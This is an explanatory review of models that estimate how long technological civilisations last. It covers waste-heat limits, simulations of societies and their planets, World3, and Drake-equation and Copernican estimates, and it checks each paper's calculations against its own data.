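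Another of their results looks wrong. They calculate that no species can use more than about 10^15 watts without making its planet uninhabitable. Spread over the Earth, that is 2 watts per square metre, which warms the planet by only 0.6 K according to their own formula. They derive this ceiling from the width of the habitable zone, the range of sunlight in which a planet can have liquid water. For a star like the Sun, that range is roughly 900 watts per square metre wide, which would put the ceiling several hundred times higher. They also use this width to argue that no technological species whose energy use grows by 1% a year can last 1,000 years on one planet. With the larger number, the limit becomes about 1,350 years.

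The model is crude, but a better one would probably not change the dates much. Balbi and Lingam compared their model with climate simulations of the United States and western Europe in 2100. For 1.2 watts per square metre of waste heat, their formula gave 0.36 K of warming and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K. If the true warming is one and a half times what the formula gives, the dates at 1% growth are only about forty years earlier.

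### Why efficiency and solar power only delay the problem

Greater efficiency makes little difference for the same reason. If everything could be done with a tenth of the energy, 10 K of warming would be delayed by about 230 years at 1% growth, or 100 years at 2.3%. Energy use would then be back at its old level and still growing. Efficiency would have to improve every year to hold energy use steady in a growing economy, and it cannot improve forever, because tasks such as lifting a load or melting steel need a minimum amount of energy. Dutil and Dumas (2007), in *Sustainability*, add the economist William Stanley Jevons's 1865 argument that people use more of a technology when greater efficiency makes it cheaper.

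Slower growth delays the warming far more, because the time available is roughly inversely proportional to the growth rate, *a*. At 0.1% a year, warming would take about 6,800 years to reach 10 K.

Solar power works differently from coal or uranium, which release energy that would otherwise have stayed locked up. Most of the sunlight that falls on a solar panel would have warmed the planet anyway. The panel adds heat only if it is darker than its surroundings and so absorbs light that would have gone back into space. If panels reflect a share *A*s of the light and turn the rest into useful power *P*, the extra heat is

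*Q* = *P* × (*A* − *A*s)/(1 − *A*s)

If *A* is 30% and the panels are perfectly black, the extra heat is 30% of the power. This delays 10 K of warming by about 120 years at 1% growth and 50 years at 2.3%. Panels that reflected 30% of the light, as the Earth does overall, would add no heat. But real panels turn only about a fifth of sunlight into electricity, so a black panel adds about 1.5 units of heat per unit of electricity.

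The planet's surface area also limits solar power. Perfectly black panels would cause 10 K of warming if they covered about a third of the planet's surface, oceans included, and about 27 K if they covered all of it. Warming of 27 K would be disastrous for people, but the planet starts to lose its water only at 42 K. So in this model, a civilisation that relied on sunlight falling on its own planet could not make that planet uninhabitable in the strict sense. It would first have to bring in more sunlight with mirrors or collectors in space.

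### Three possible trajectories

Balbi and Lingam describe three paths that fit their results. On the first, a species keeps increasing its energy use exponentially and goes extinct, typically within 1,000 years. On the second, it stops or nearly stops growing, and may shrink. On the third, it moves part of its energy use into space, where it can get rid of heat over a much larger area. They also mention ways to raise the limit, such as shading the planet from its star or moving it to a wider orbit.

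The first path requires people to keep increasing their energy use while the heat is killing them. If energy use grows by 2.3% a year, warming from waste heat takes about a century to rise from one degree to ten, and at 1% it takes more than two centuries. If the damage shrank the economy, waste heat production would fall too, unlike the carbon dioxide already in the air. Balbi and Lingam accept that growth might cause a collapse instead of extinction, and that the collapse would slow further growth. Their formula leaves out this feedback, which simulations of civilisations and their planets try to include.

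The third path does not allow exponential growth to continue forever either. Power stations in orbit do not help if they beam their energy down to the planet, because people there still turn it into heat. Factories and other users of energy have to move too. Eventually even space is too small, as the engineer Colin McInnes argued in 2002. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, describe his argument, which he called the "light cage". Suppose that a civilisation needs a volume of space proportional to its size, and that it grows by a fraction γ each year. The radius *r* of a sphere grows a third as fast as its volume in percentage terms, so the frontier moves outwards at a speed of γ*r*/3. It reaches the speed of light *c* when

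*r* = 3*c*/γ

At 2% annual growth, a civilisation spreading through space would have to expand faster than light once it reached about 150 light years from home, in a galaxy about 100,000 light years across. Von Hoerner estimated that humanity would reach this limit around the year 2500. According to McInnes, the civilisation then either collapses or agrees to stop growing.

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, use the same choice to explain why we see no other civilisations. They argue that exponential growth may not be sustainable, in which case any civilisation that attempts it must either switch to slower growth or collapse. Neither kind would be likely to fill the galaxy and still be there for us to see. This is their answer to the usual argument that a single expanding civilisation should have filled the galaxy by now. They do not say which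 outcome is more common, and they consider it unclear whether humanity will collapse.

### Reasons to expect failure

Dutil and Dumas are more pessimistic. They expect the first crisis when waste heat reaches 1 watt per square metre, which they say will take less than a century at 2% growth. They equate this limit with 127 terawatts (trillion watts), but they calculate that figure from the area of the Earth's disc. Over the whole surface, the limit is about 510 terawatts, which would take more than 160 years to reach at 2% growth. They argue that a civilisation can survive only by strictly controlling its use of resources, and that this is very hard in a complex society. They therefore think it likely that most civilisations last only a few hundred years. Growth does have to stop within about that time for physical reasons, but their expectation that most civilisations will fail to stop it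 depends on a judgement about politics.

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, propose a mechanism for failure. It comes from research on cities by the physicist Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, who found that wages, patents, crime and total energy use rise faster than population. Some of these quantities are proportional to *N*^β, where *N* is the population and β is about 1.2, so a city twice as large produces about 2.3 times as much. Bettencourt's equation for a city's growth is

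d*N*/d*t* = (*Y*₀/*E*)*N*^β − (*R*/*E*)*N*

Here *Y*₀*N*^β is the flow of resources, *R* is what it takes to maintain one person, and *E* is what it takes to add one. If β is above 1, the percentage growth rate increases as the city grows, and the population in the equation becomes infinite at a definite date. No real city can follow that curve to the end, so either the city collapses or an innovation must start a new curve, which becomes infinite at a later date.

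The time between these crises is proportional to 1/*N*^(β − 1). With β at 1.2, it falls by 37% each time the population, *N*, grows tenfold. Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet is turning the whole world into something like a single city, with the same kind of growth. Sooner or later the next crisis would come before people had found the next innovation, which Wong and Bartlett call burnout. The alternative is a "homeostatic awakening", in which a civilisation recognises where it is heading and works out how to level off before it burns out. *L*, the time for which a civilisation can be detected, would then be either very short or very long. Wong and Bartlett cite smaller successes, such as the ban on whaling, as signs that people can change course.

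Wong and Bartlett acknowledge that there is no evidence for the hypothesis yet. Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, object that a pattern found in cities need not hold for a civilisation. The pattern varies even among cities, and in India β for crime is about 0.87. Wong and Bartlett mention abandoned cities such as Angkor and Babylon, but Jackson and Criado-Perez consider these local collapses, after which neighbours and successors took over much of what was left. They add that governments can learn from one another's crises, which the model leaves out.

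World population is a test case for this kind of growth. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found that population had long grown at a rate proportional to its own square, which corresponds to a β of 2. Von Hoerner calculated that it would become infinite in 2026 if this pattern continued. It is now late 2026, and the population is about eight billion. As Mullan and Haqq-Misra describe, the growth rate has fallen since the 1970s, as living conditions and education improved and people had fewer children. Growth slowed without a global collapse or a collective decision to slow it. Wong and Bartlett allow that a civilisation might level off by accident.

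### Does growth end in collapse?

Wright and colleagues agree that even modest exponential growth soon runs into physical limits. But they argue that neither the light cage nor the sustainability solution adequately explains why reaching a limit must cause permanent collapse instead of slower growth. This objection is stronger against Dutil and Dumas than against Haqq-Misra and Baum, who explicitly allow for slower growth.

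They also argue that slow growth at home would not prevent a civilisation from settling the galaxy, because a settlement would need to send out only one ship every 10,000 years, for any reason. An explanation of the galaxy's silence based on sustainability would therefore have to apply to every settlement of every species at all times. Wright and colleagues call the assumption that one culture's behaviour holds for all of them the "monocultural fallacy". This objection is a serious problem for explaining the silence, but it matters less for the claim that civilisations tend to destroy their environment, which can be true even if many of them do not.

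The waste-heat calculation shows that energy use on one planet cannot keep growing at 1% or 2% a year for a thousand years, but not that civilisations fail to stop in time. Showing that would require evidence about how societies behave as they approach a limit, and humanity is still far from this one.

Past energy use gives only limited evidence of how growth will continue. Von Hoerner assumed growth of 7% a year, based on Western economies during a boom. If the whole world had grown that fast since 1965, it would have been using about 270 terawatts in 2024. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (Gurovich, 2026) puts actual use that year at 20 terawatts, up from 5 in 1965. Mullan and Haqq-Misra took two growth rates from the historical record and found that waste heat would cause 12 K of warming by 2370 at 2% a year, or by 2290 at 2.6%. They also found that if energy use levels off at about three times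 today's, waste heat never adds more than about 0.04 K.

Nobody can yet tell whether humanity's energy use is growing exponentially or linearly. Gurovich fitted the data from 1965 to 2024 with exponential growth of 2% a year and with a straight line that rises by about a quarter of a terawatt each year. The two fit equally well, so his data do not establish that growth is slower than exponential, as he describes it. On the straight line, percentage growth has already fallen from nearly 5% a year to about 1.2%. Waste heat will warm the planet by 10 K in about 340 years if the exponential curve continues, or in about 73,000 years if the straight line does.

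## Simulations of civilisations and their planets

Unlike the waste-heat calculations, simulations include feedback between a population and its planet. The population changes the planet, the changed planet affects the population, and the simulations track both over centuries.

Frank and Sullivan sketched a very small example in 2013, with one equation for a source of energy such as forest, *E*, and one for the number of people, *N*:

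d*E*/d*t* = *bE*(1 − *E*/*K*) − α*EN*

d*N*/d*t* = *c*α*EN* − *dN*

Left alone, the forest grows until it reaches the largest size the land can hold, *K*. People cut it down at a rate that depends on how much forest there is, how many people there are, and how good they are at cutting it (α). Each unit harvested supports *c* births, and people die at the rate *d*. Births equal deaths when the forest's size, *E*, is *d*/(*c*α). If *K* is larger than that, the population always settles at this balance, sometimes after shrinking swings.

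The population in these equations can shrink a great deal, but it cannot cause its own permanent collapse. A thinner forest is harder to harvest, so hunger reduces the population before all the trees are gone, and the forest then recovers fully. To produce a permanent collapse, the modeller has to add lasting damage.

### Steady states, die-offs and collapses

*The Anthropocene Generalized* (Frank, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2018) includes environmental damage in its model. (The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the period in which humans dominate changes to the Earth.) One equation describes the state of the planet and another the size of the population. Using resources lets the population grow faster, but it also pushes the planet away from its original state, which lowers the number of people it can support. The first of three versions has a single resource. The second has two,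 one less harmful than the other, as solar power is less harmful than oil. In the third, the planet keeps changing by itself once people have pushed it far enough.

All three versions produced the same classes of outcome:

- a steady state, in which the population levels off at a number the planet can support;
- a die-off, in which the population overshoots that number, falls, and settles at a lower level;
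- a collapse, in which it falls rapidly towards zero.

Frank told Scientific American's *Alien Anthropocene* that some simulated populations reached a balance only after 90% of their members had died, and he doubted that a complex technological civilisation could survive such a die-off. The University of Rochester's *Alien apocalypse* also describes a case in which people notice the damage and switch to the cleaner resource. Conditions level off for a while, but the population then collapses because the switch came too late.

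*How do we know there is such a thing as a long-term...*, a post on the EA Forum, reports that Frank gave the steady state, the die-off and the collapse roughly equal odds in the model. These odds come from counting outcomes across the settings his team tried, so they would have found more collapses if they had tried more planets that were easily pushed out of balance.

### Burning fuel on other planets

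Savitch, Frank and colleagues (2021) modelled a more realistic planet in *Triggering a Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"*. Their simulated civilisation gets all its energy by burning fuel, which releases carbon dioxide, and a climate model calculates the resulting warming. They then asked whether humanity would have caused climate change if Earth had had a different orbit or atmosphere.

The amount of carbon dioxide in the air, *P*, rises in proportion to the population:

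d*P*/d*t* = *CN*

*C* is the amount that each person adds per year. The climate model divides the planet into bands of latitude and works out how much sunlight each band absorbs, how much heat it radiates, and how much heat flows between bands. The average over all bands is the planet's temperature, *T*. The population changes according to

d*N*/d*t* = min[*NR*₊, *R*₀(*N*max − *N*)] − *NR*₋

The first part of the right-hand side is growth and the second is loss from warming. The term *R*₊ is the growth rate with the help of technology:

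*R*₊ = *R*₀(1 + (*P* − *P*₀)/Δ*P*)

*R*₀ is the growth rate before industry and *P*₀ the starting level of carbon dioxide. Savitch and colleagues use the carbon dioxide released so far as a measure of technical progress, and each extra Δ*P* of it raises the growth rate by another *R*₀. The "min" means that the model uses whichever of the two terms in the brackets is smaller, so growth slows as the population nears the planet's carrying capacity, *N*max. The loss from warming depends on the square of the temperature rise:

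*R*₋ = *R*₀((*T* − *T*₀)/Δ*T*)²

Δ*T* is the civilisation's temperature tolerance. Once the planet has warmed by that much, the loss cancels the whole of the original growth rate.

Savitch and colleagues calibrated the model on Earth, starting in 1820 with 1.29 billion people and 284 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide. They set Δ*T* at 5 K and Δ*P* at 30 ppm. They then adjusted the death rate and the emissions per person to fit the curves to the historical record, and judged the match excellent.

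It is less convincing on a closer look. Savitch (2020), an undergraduate thesis on the same model, lists a growth rate of 0.5% a year, a carrying capacity of 20 billion, and emissions of about 2.2 ppm a year for eight billion people. Solving the equations from 1820 with those values gives six billion people by about 1965, but the real population reached that number in 1999. The model gets there too early because it applies modern emissions per person even in 1820. The published curve follows the data much more closely, so it may be based on somewhat different values.

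Population growth in the model also slows for a doubtful reason. At today's level of carbon dioxide, the model's technology term would make the population grow by nearly 3% a year, and only the carrying capacity holds growth below 1%. Real growth slowed because people had fewer children, which the equations do not represent.

### The forcing parameter γ

Savitch and colleagues found that one number largely determines the result. They call it γ, the normalised forcing:

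γ = *DCN*max/(*R*₀Δ*T*)

*D* is the warming from each extra part per million at the start. γ is the timescale of population growth divided by the time a full planet would take to warm by Δ*T*. With the thesis's settings, the growth timescale is 1/0.005, or 200 years. Twenty billion people would add 5.5 ppm a year and warm the planet by 5 K in about 80 years, so γ is about 2.5. The paper's best fit for Earth is 1.94, and one of the thesis's graphs shows 2.08.

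If γ is well above 1, warming cuts population growth short before the population reaches the planet's carrying capacity. If γ is well below 1, the population reaches the carrying capacity first. All three figures for Earth are slightly above 1. The paper's figure would drop to 0.97 if either Earth could support 10 billion people instead of 20 billion, or people could tolerate 10 K of warming instead of 5 K. Nobody has measured either quantity well enough to rule out these alternatives.

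The table shows four of the simulated planets. Three of them start with a different level of carbon dioxide from Earth's but have Earth's pre-industrial temperature, because their atmospheres offset the effect of being at a different distance from the star.

| Distance from the star (Earth = 1) | Carbon dioxide at the start (ppm) | γ | Peak population as a share of carrying capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
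| 0.974 | 9 | 181 | about 0.1% |
| 1.021 | 284 | 2.7 | 53% |
| 1.029 | 5,500 | 0.25 | 89% |
| 1.06 | 24,000 | 0.09 | over 98% |

The warming from added carbon dioxide is roughly proportional to the percentage increase in its concentration. An extra 100 ppm is a more than tenfold increase on the first planet and makes almost no difference on the last. A civilisation on the first planet would wreck its climate at the start of industrialisation, when it had perhaps 20 million people. On the second planet, the most like Earth, the population peaks at 10.5 billion and halves over the next two centuries.

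Savitch and colleagues then ran the model over a grid of distances and starting temperatures. Only the outermost orbits at each temperature had a γ below 1. They conclude that warming cuts growth short on "most" of the planets where complex life could arise, but don't give a percentage. After the peak, most populations fell by a fifth within a few centuries, and those on the hottest planets did so within decades. With a temperature tolerance of 10 K, the fall by a fifth took 384 years on average and less than 200 years in 22% of runs. With tolerances below 5 K, most populations declined rapidly.

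The result that warming would cut growth short in most of the habitable zone depends on a biological assumption. Savitch and colleagues left out every planet that starts with more than 5,000 ppm of carbon dioxide, because that may be the most people can tolerate. According to Savitch, this makes the Sun's habitable zone about 65% narrower. The excluded planets have a γ of roughly a quarter or less. If civilisations could arise on them as well, warming would cut growth short in at most about a third of the habitable zone, which would reverse the result. Savitch and colleagues acknowledge that life elsewhere may tolerate more carbon dioxide, and they put the limit for animals on Earth about ten times higher than for people. They also note that a population that fills its planet is not safe, since it then depends on everything the planet can provide.

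The civilisation in this model cannot respond to warming by changing fuels or cutting its emissions, and nothing removes carbon dioxide from the air. The planet therefore keeps warming as long as anyone is left, and every population eventually declines. The simulation shows only whether the decline begins before or after the population has filled the planet.

A response would change the outcome completely. Suppose that people on an Earth-like planet stopped emitting carbon dioxide at some point and the temperature then stayed where it was. The same equations have a steady state, at a population of

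*N* = *N*max/(1 + ((*T* − *T*₀)/Δ*T*)²)

If they stopped after 2.5 K of warming, the population would settle at 16 billion, compared with 10 billion if they stopped after 5 K. Savitch and colleagues say their study is about what triggers climate change and that they leave its management to later work. Their result supports the first part of the claim about a dangerous period, that technology brings the power to wreck the planet, but provides little evidence about whether civilisations go on to do it.

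### Ten futures for humanity

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, by Celia Blanco, Jacob Haqq-Misra and George Profitiliotis, allows for recovery as well as collapse. It uses ten scenarios for humanity in the year 3000, which Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Ravi Kopparapu had published in 2025. They built these by combining possible political, economic, social and technological conditions and discarding combinations that were inconsistent. The scenarios range from "Big Brother is Watching", an authoritarian state short of resources, to "Out of Eden", in which people live in harmony with nature and machines.

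In the simulation, a civilisation starts with a stock of resources and uses up a fixed amount every year. It collapses when the stock runs out or when a disaster strikes, which has a fixed chance of happening each year. It then lies dormant for some decades, gets back a fraction of the original stock and starts again. This recovery follows every collapse, so a civilisation cannot go extinct.

Blanco and her colleagues simulated 1,000 years of each scenario 200 times, varying most of the settings slightly. In seven of the ten scenarios, the civilisation collapsed in every run. It never collapsed in "Golden Age" or "Out of Eden", and it avoided collapse in about two-thirds of the runs of "Transhumanism". The share of time for which a civilisation was active ranged from 38% in "Living with the Land" to 100%.

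A pocket calculator gives nearly the same results. In "Big Brother is Watching", the civilisation has 400 units of resources and uses 1.2 a year, so the stock lasts 333 years. The yearly chance of a disaster is 0.3%. If *D* is the number of years the stock lasts and *h* the yearly hazard, the average time to the first collapse is

(1 − exp(−*hD*))/*h*

which comes to about 211 years. The simulation gave slightly under 210. The table applies the formula to all seven scenarios that always collapsed.

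| Scenario | Starting stock | Used per year | Years until the stock runs out | Yearly hazard | Average first collapse, by hand (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Brother is Watching | 400 | 1.2 | 333 | 0.3% | 211 |
| Wild West | 700 | 1.5 | 467 | 0.1% | 373 |
| Living with the Land | 600 | 2.5 | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| Sword of Damocles | 1,600 | 1.0 | 1,600 | 0.5% | 199 |
| Restoration | 400 | 1.5 | 267 | 0.1% | 234 |
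| Ouroboros | 800 | 1.3 | 615 | 0 | 615 |
| Deus Ex Machina | 900 | 1.3 | 692 | 0 | 692 |

The simulation gave 223 years for "Restoration" and 689 for "Deus Ex Machina". In six of the seven scenarios, the stock ran out well before the end of the 1,000 years, so every run had to collapse. In "Sword of Damocles" the stock would have lasted, but the chance of escaping a 0.5% annual hazard for 1,000 years is about one in 150. "Golden Age" and "Out of Eden" never collapsed because they used up no resources and faced no hazard.

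In "Living with the Land", the civilisation is active for 240 years and dormant for 100, then gets back a tenth of its stock, which lasts 24 years. The cycle of 100 dormant years and 24 active ones then repeats, so the civilisation is active for 384 of the first 1,000 years, which gives the 38%.

These results are not informative because their inputs did not come from evidence. Blanco and her colleagues write that their values for collapse and recovery "are not based on empirical observation". They chose the values to suit each story, assuming, for instance, that a society recovers better when many people share power. They conclude that a civilisation's fate is "less a matter of luck than of design", but the simulation guarantees this result because whoever wrote each scenario decided how fast the civilisation would use up its stock.

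Their comparison of the settings is more useful. They varied one setting at a time and found that the rate of resource use and the fraction of resources recovered after a collapse usually made the largest difference, except in "Sword of Damocles", where the hazard mattered most. Small changes had large effects near a threshold and almost none elsewhere. This is partly because of the cut-off at 1,000 years. A civilisation with 800 units of resources does not run out within that period if it uses less than 0.8 a year, but does if it uses slightly more than 0.8. They suggest storing knowledge and seeds to raise the fraction recovered. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway, for example, stores more than a million seed samples.

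Changing the share of technology that survives a collapse made no noticeable difference, because technology in this model has no effect on resources, hazards or recovery. Real technology affects all three. It can open up new resources, as Blanco and her colleagues acknowledge, and it creates new hazards.

### Forests and a race to leave the planet

*Deforestation and world population sustainability* (Bologna and Aquino, 2020) simulates a race between deforestation and technology. Its most optimistic estimate of humanity's chance of avoiding a catastrophic collapse is less than 10%.

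For the forests, they adapted a model of Easter Island, whose supposed collapse archaeologists now dispute. The human population, *N*, grows towards a limit proportional to the area of forest, *R*, while people cut the forest down:

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/(β*R*))

d*R*/d*t* = *r*′*R*(1 − *R*/*R*c) − *a*₀*NR*

Here β is the number of people that each square kilometre of forest can support, *R*c is the original forest area of 60 million square kilometres, and *a*₀ measures how fast each person clears forest. The population can grow by 1% a year (*r*), but the forest can regrow by only 0.1% (*r*′). Bologna and Aquino call the moment when the population peaks the "no-return point". It comes 22 years after 2000 if β is 170, which they consider the most realistic value, and 130 years after 2000 if β is 700.

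Technology, measured by energy use, grows exponentially with random pauses that represent recessions. A civilisation succeeds if, before the no-return point, it can use as much energy as the Sun gives out, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. They assume that it could then spread through the solar system or find some other replacement for forests. Between pauses, technology doubles every two years, about as often as the number of transistors on a chip doubles under Moore's law. They counted how many of 10,000 simulated histories succeeded. Fewer than 10% did with β at 700, and none could with β at 170 unless technology grew more than four times as fast as Moore's law.

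The preferred version, with β at 170, has already failed. It predicts that the world's population would peak at about 6.1 billion around 2022, but the real population passed 8 billion that year and is still growing. The population was already well above 6.1 billion when the paper came out.

People can stop deforestation without using the entire output of a star, by farming existing land better, protecting forests or planting trees. Energy use also grows more slowly than the number of transistors on a chip. At its actual rate of about 2% a year, humanity would need more than 1,500 years to use a star's entire output. A realistic growth rate would therefore reduce the probability of success from under 10% to practically zero, but only because Bologna and Aquino count every other way of saving the forests as a failure.

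Bologna and Aquino also overstate how fast forests are disappearing. They take the loss of 2.3 million square kilometres between 2000 and 2012 and assume that clearing continues at the same rate per person. The satellite survey by Matthew Hansen and colleagues that produced this figure also found 0.8 million square kilometres of new forest in the same period. Bologna and Aquino admit that constant rates are a rough approximation, but think large changes are unlikely within a few decades without very strong collective efforts.

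Even if the model were right about the peak, the decline it predicts would be slower than "catastrophic collapse" suggests. With β at 170, the population takes more than two centuries to halve and eventually settles at around 900 million. That would still count as a collapse, but most of the decline would come from deaths slightly exceeding births for a very long time. Bologna and Aquino argue that a real decline would be chaotic and therefore faster. They may be right, but the model's equations include nothing that would produce this effect.

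### World3 and *The Limits to Growth*

The best-known simulation of this kind is much older and far more detailed. In 1972 Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens published *The Limits to Growth*, which used a computer model called World3. It simulates population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources such as oil and metals from 1900 to 2100, with dozens of feedbacks between them.

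In the book's standard run, industry uses up the resources that are easiest to reach. Extracting the rest takes a growing share of the world's machinery and investment, until too little is left to replace what wears out. Industrial output then falls. Farming, which depends on industry for fertiliser and fuel, falls with it, and the death rate rises. Population peaks and declines during the twenty-first century. In a run with twice the resources, industry grows for longer and produces so much pollution that it ruins farming instead. The model avoids collapse when people deliberately limit both population and industrial growth early enough.

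Economists and others objected that the model underrated technology. In 1973 a group at the University of Sussex, led by Sam Cole, showed that the simulated collapse did not happen if resource discovery, recycling and pollution control all improved by one or two per cent a year. The Meadows team thought such steady progress unrealistic, because new technology costs money and takes decades to spread. The disagreement over Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model is also about whether a growing economy produces safety fast enough to offset the harm it does.

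Researchers can compare World3 with half a century of data, which they cannot do with simulations of other planets. In *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021), Gaya Herrington compared four of its scenarios with figures on population, food, industry, pollution and other quantities. The closest fits were the scenario with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and one with very rapid technical progress, in which output declines but population does not collapse. The worst fit was the scenario in which humanity deliberately stabilises. In *Recalibration of Limits to Growth* (2023), Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's settings to fit recent data as closely as possible. The new version still overshoots and collapses, but most quantities peak a few years later and somewhat higher than in the original standard run.

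The good fit supports a collapse less than it appears to, because the scenarios that Herrington compared are almost identical until about 2020 and differ mainly afterwards. Data from the years of growth can show that World3 describes growth well, but they can fit both a scenario that ends in collapse and one that does not. The size of the remaining resource stock also strongly affects the outcome, but nobody can observe it directly because it depends on what people will be able to extract in future. The next ten or twenty years will be a much better test. In Nebel and colleagues' version, industrial output and food production start to fall within about a decade of its publication. If they keep rising through the 2030s, that version is wrong.

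### From simulated runs to real civilisations

Frank has defended modelling civilisations that no one has seen. In his interview with Scientific American, he compared this to physicists describing the Higgs boson in 1964, before its detection in 2012. He argued that scientists understand planetary climates well from studying those of Venus, Mars and Saturn's moon Titan, and that living things anywhere must consume energy and produce waste.

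This is a good defence of the planetary half of the models. A planet with little carbon dioxide will warm more from burning a given amount of fuel than one with a lot, regardless of who lives there. The half that describes the civilisation has no comparable theory. Nobody can derive from physics how much warming a society can withstand, how many children its members will have, or how soon they will give up a harmful fuel, and the simulations' results depend heavily on all three.

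Models like these are therefore more useful for comparing feedbacks than for predicting what will happen to a civilisation. A modeller can switch one feedback on or off and see what changes. In Frank and Sullivan's model the forest always recovers, but the 2018 models include lasting damage, so a switch to clean energy can come too late. Doubling the resources in World3 replaces a shortage with a pollution crisis, which someone worried only about running out of oil would not expect. These results suggest where a real civilisation might be vulnerable, but Frank says his team is not predicting what must happen on any particular planet.

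To estimate from such models how often civilisations fail, researchers would have to weight each setting by how common it really is. The share of runs that end in collapse depends on which settings they tried, and a setting used in half the runs might be rare in the galaxy. Astronomers could eventually measure how common each planetary setting is. If telescopes found that most temperate rocky planets have thousands of parts per million of carbon dioxide, then under Savitch and colleagues' model, Earth would be unusually easy to overheat. For societies, the only measurements come from Earth, where people have sometimes, but not always, noticed the damage they were doing in time to stop.

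## Estimates from astronomical silence and from time already survived

Some researchers don't model societies when they estimate how long civilisations last. They start from two facts: people have detected no other civilisation, and humanity is still here.

### A limit on *L* from silence

Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, use a short form of the Drake equation:

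*N* = *N*EH × *f* × *L*/*L*s

*N* is the expected number of civilisations in the galaxy at any one time, and *N*EH is the number of Earth-like planets. A fraction *f* of these planets eventually produces a technological civilisation, which lasts *L* years. *L*s is how long a planet can support life, so *L*/*L*s is the fraction of that time in which its civilisation exists.

Rahvar and Rouhani take a million planets, each habitable for five billion years. Since we know of no civilisation but our own, they require *N* to be at most one. That gives

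*L* ≤ *L*s/(*N*EH × *f*) = 5,000/*f* years

In their most optimistic case, every Earth-like planet produces a civilisation, so *f* is 1 and the limit is 5,000 years. They stress that this is an upper bound, not a prediction.

The limit depends heavily on the inputs. Rahvar and Rouhani consider anything from 100,000 to ten million Earth-like planets plausible, which gives limits from 50,000 years down to 500. The value of *f* matters even more. Silence restricts only the product of *f* and *L*, so a smaller *f* allows a longer *L*. If one planet in a thousand produces a civilisation, the limit is five million years. If one in a million does, it is five billion years, which is as long as the planet stays habitable and therefore no limit at all.

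Setting *f* at 1 looks strange when more planets are counted as suitable. *A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species* (Frank and Sullivan, 2015) uses a looser definition of a suitable planet and finds 60 billion in our galaxy. With that number, the same formula would limit a civilisation's lifetime to one month. Frank and Sullivan calculate that another technological species has probably arisen in the galaxy at some time if the chance per planet is above one in 60 billion. If the chance is far below that, there were never any others, and their absence is no evidence about how long civilisations last.

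Requiring *N* to be at most one is also stricter than the silence justifies. If the expected number of other civilisations is one, there is a 37% chance that none exists. If it is three, which would put *L* at 15,000 years, the chance is still 5%.

Other civilisations could also exist without our noticing. Rahvar and Rouhani estimate that two civilisations in the galaxy would need about 200,000 years to find each other at a tenth of the speed of light. They accept that lifetimes between 5,000 and 100,000 years are consistent with what we observe. Against longer lifetimes, they argue that the signals of any civilisation that broadcast within the last 100,000 years should be reaching us now, but some of those signals would already have passed us. If a civilisation 1,000 light years away fell silent 50,000 years ago, its last signal passed us 49,000 years ago.

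Signals that reach us may be too faint to detect. According to *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), the ordinary radiation of a civilisation like ours is detectable from about 60 light years away. Only a few thousand stars are that close. On Rahvar and Rouhani's figures, one star in 100,000 has an Earth-like planet, so probably none of these stars has one.

### Uncertainty about the origin of life

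Sandberg and his colleagues argue that the Fermi paradox comes from treating guesses as known values. In their made-up example, the chance that a star has a civilisation is the product of nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2. Using the middle value, 0.1, for all nine gives one civilisation per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy is then less than one in 10⁴³. But if the factors vary at random over their full range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low values are enough to make the product tiny.

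They then did the same with the Drake equation. By far the most uncertain term is the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins, since nobody knows how often simple chemicals assemble into something that can evolve. They gave the rate at which life begins a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). For *L* they allowed anything from 100 to ten billion years. Before considering the silence, they found a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

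The table shows how their estimates change with different kinds of silence.

| Evidence | Chance that we are alone in the galaxy | Median fraction of habitable planets with life | Median *L* (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 0.64 | 1,000,000 |
| No signals from 1,000 stars | 53% | 0.09 | 860,000 |
| No civilisation within about 60 light years | 57% | 0.000003 | 450,000 |
| No civilisation using most of a galaxy's starlight | 66% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 900,000 |
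| No settlers in our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 3 × 10⁻³⁸ | 1,000,000 |

The estimate for life falls by up to a factor of 10³⁷, while the estimate for *L* never falls by much more than half.

A smaller example shows why. Suppose it is equally likely that every Earth-like planet produces a civilisation or that almost none do, and that civilisations are equally likely to last 1,000 years or ten million. With a million such planets, common and long-lived civilisations would mean about 2,000 in the galaxy today, which the silence practically rules out. The other three combinations leave the galaxy empty or nearly so. The chance that civilisations are short-lived therefore rises from 50% to about 65%. It would rise only to 52% if we had started 90% sure that civilisations are rare, but to almost 100% if we had known that they are common.

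The conclusion depends on how uncertain the early steps are. Sandberg and colleagues say that it could change if that uncertainty covered less than seven orders of magnitude, or if the share of civilisations that become detectable were extremely uncertain. Their spread of 50 orders of magnitude comes mainly from theoretical arguments about chemistry. Widening the uncertainty mostly adds cases in which life is rare, because a fraction can be arbitrarily small but cannot exceed one. If astronomers found life that had begun independently on another planet, a rare origin of life would become a less plausible explanation for the silence, and a short *L* would become more likely.

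### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed a way to predict how long something will last from its age alone, in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). If there is nothing special about the moment at which you observe it, that moment has only a 5% chance of falling in the first or last fortieth of the thing's existence. At the start of the long stretch in between, one-fortieth of its life is over and the future is 39 times as long as the past. At the end, the future is one thirty-ninth as long as the past. In general, the chance that it lasts at least *Y* times as long again is

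1/(1 + *Y*)

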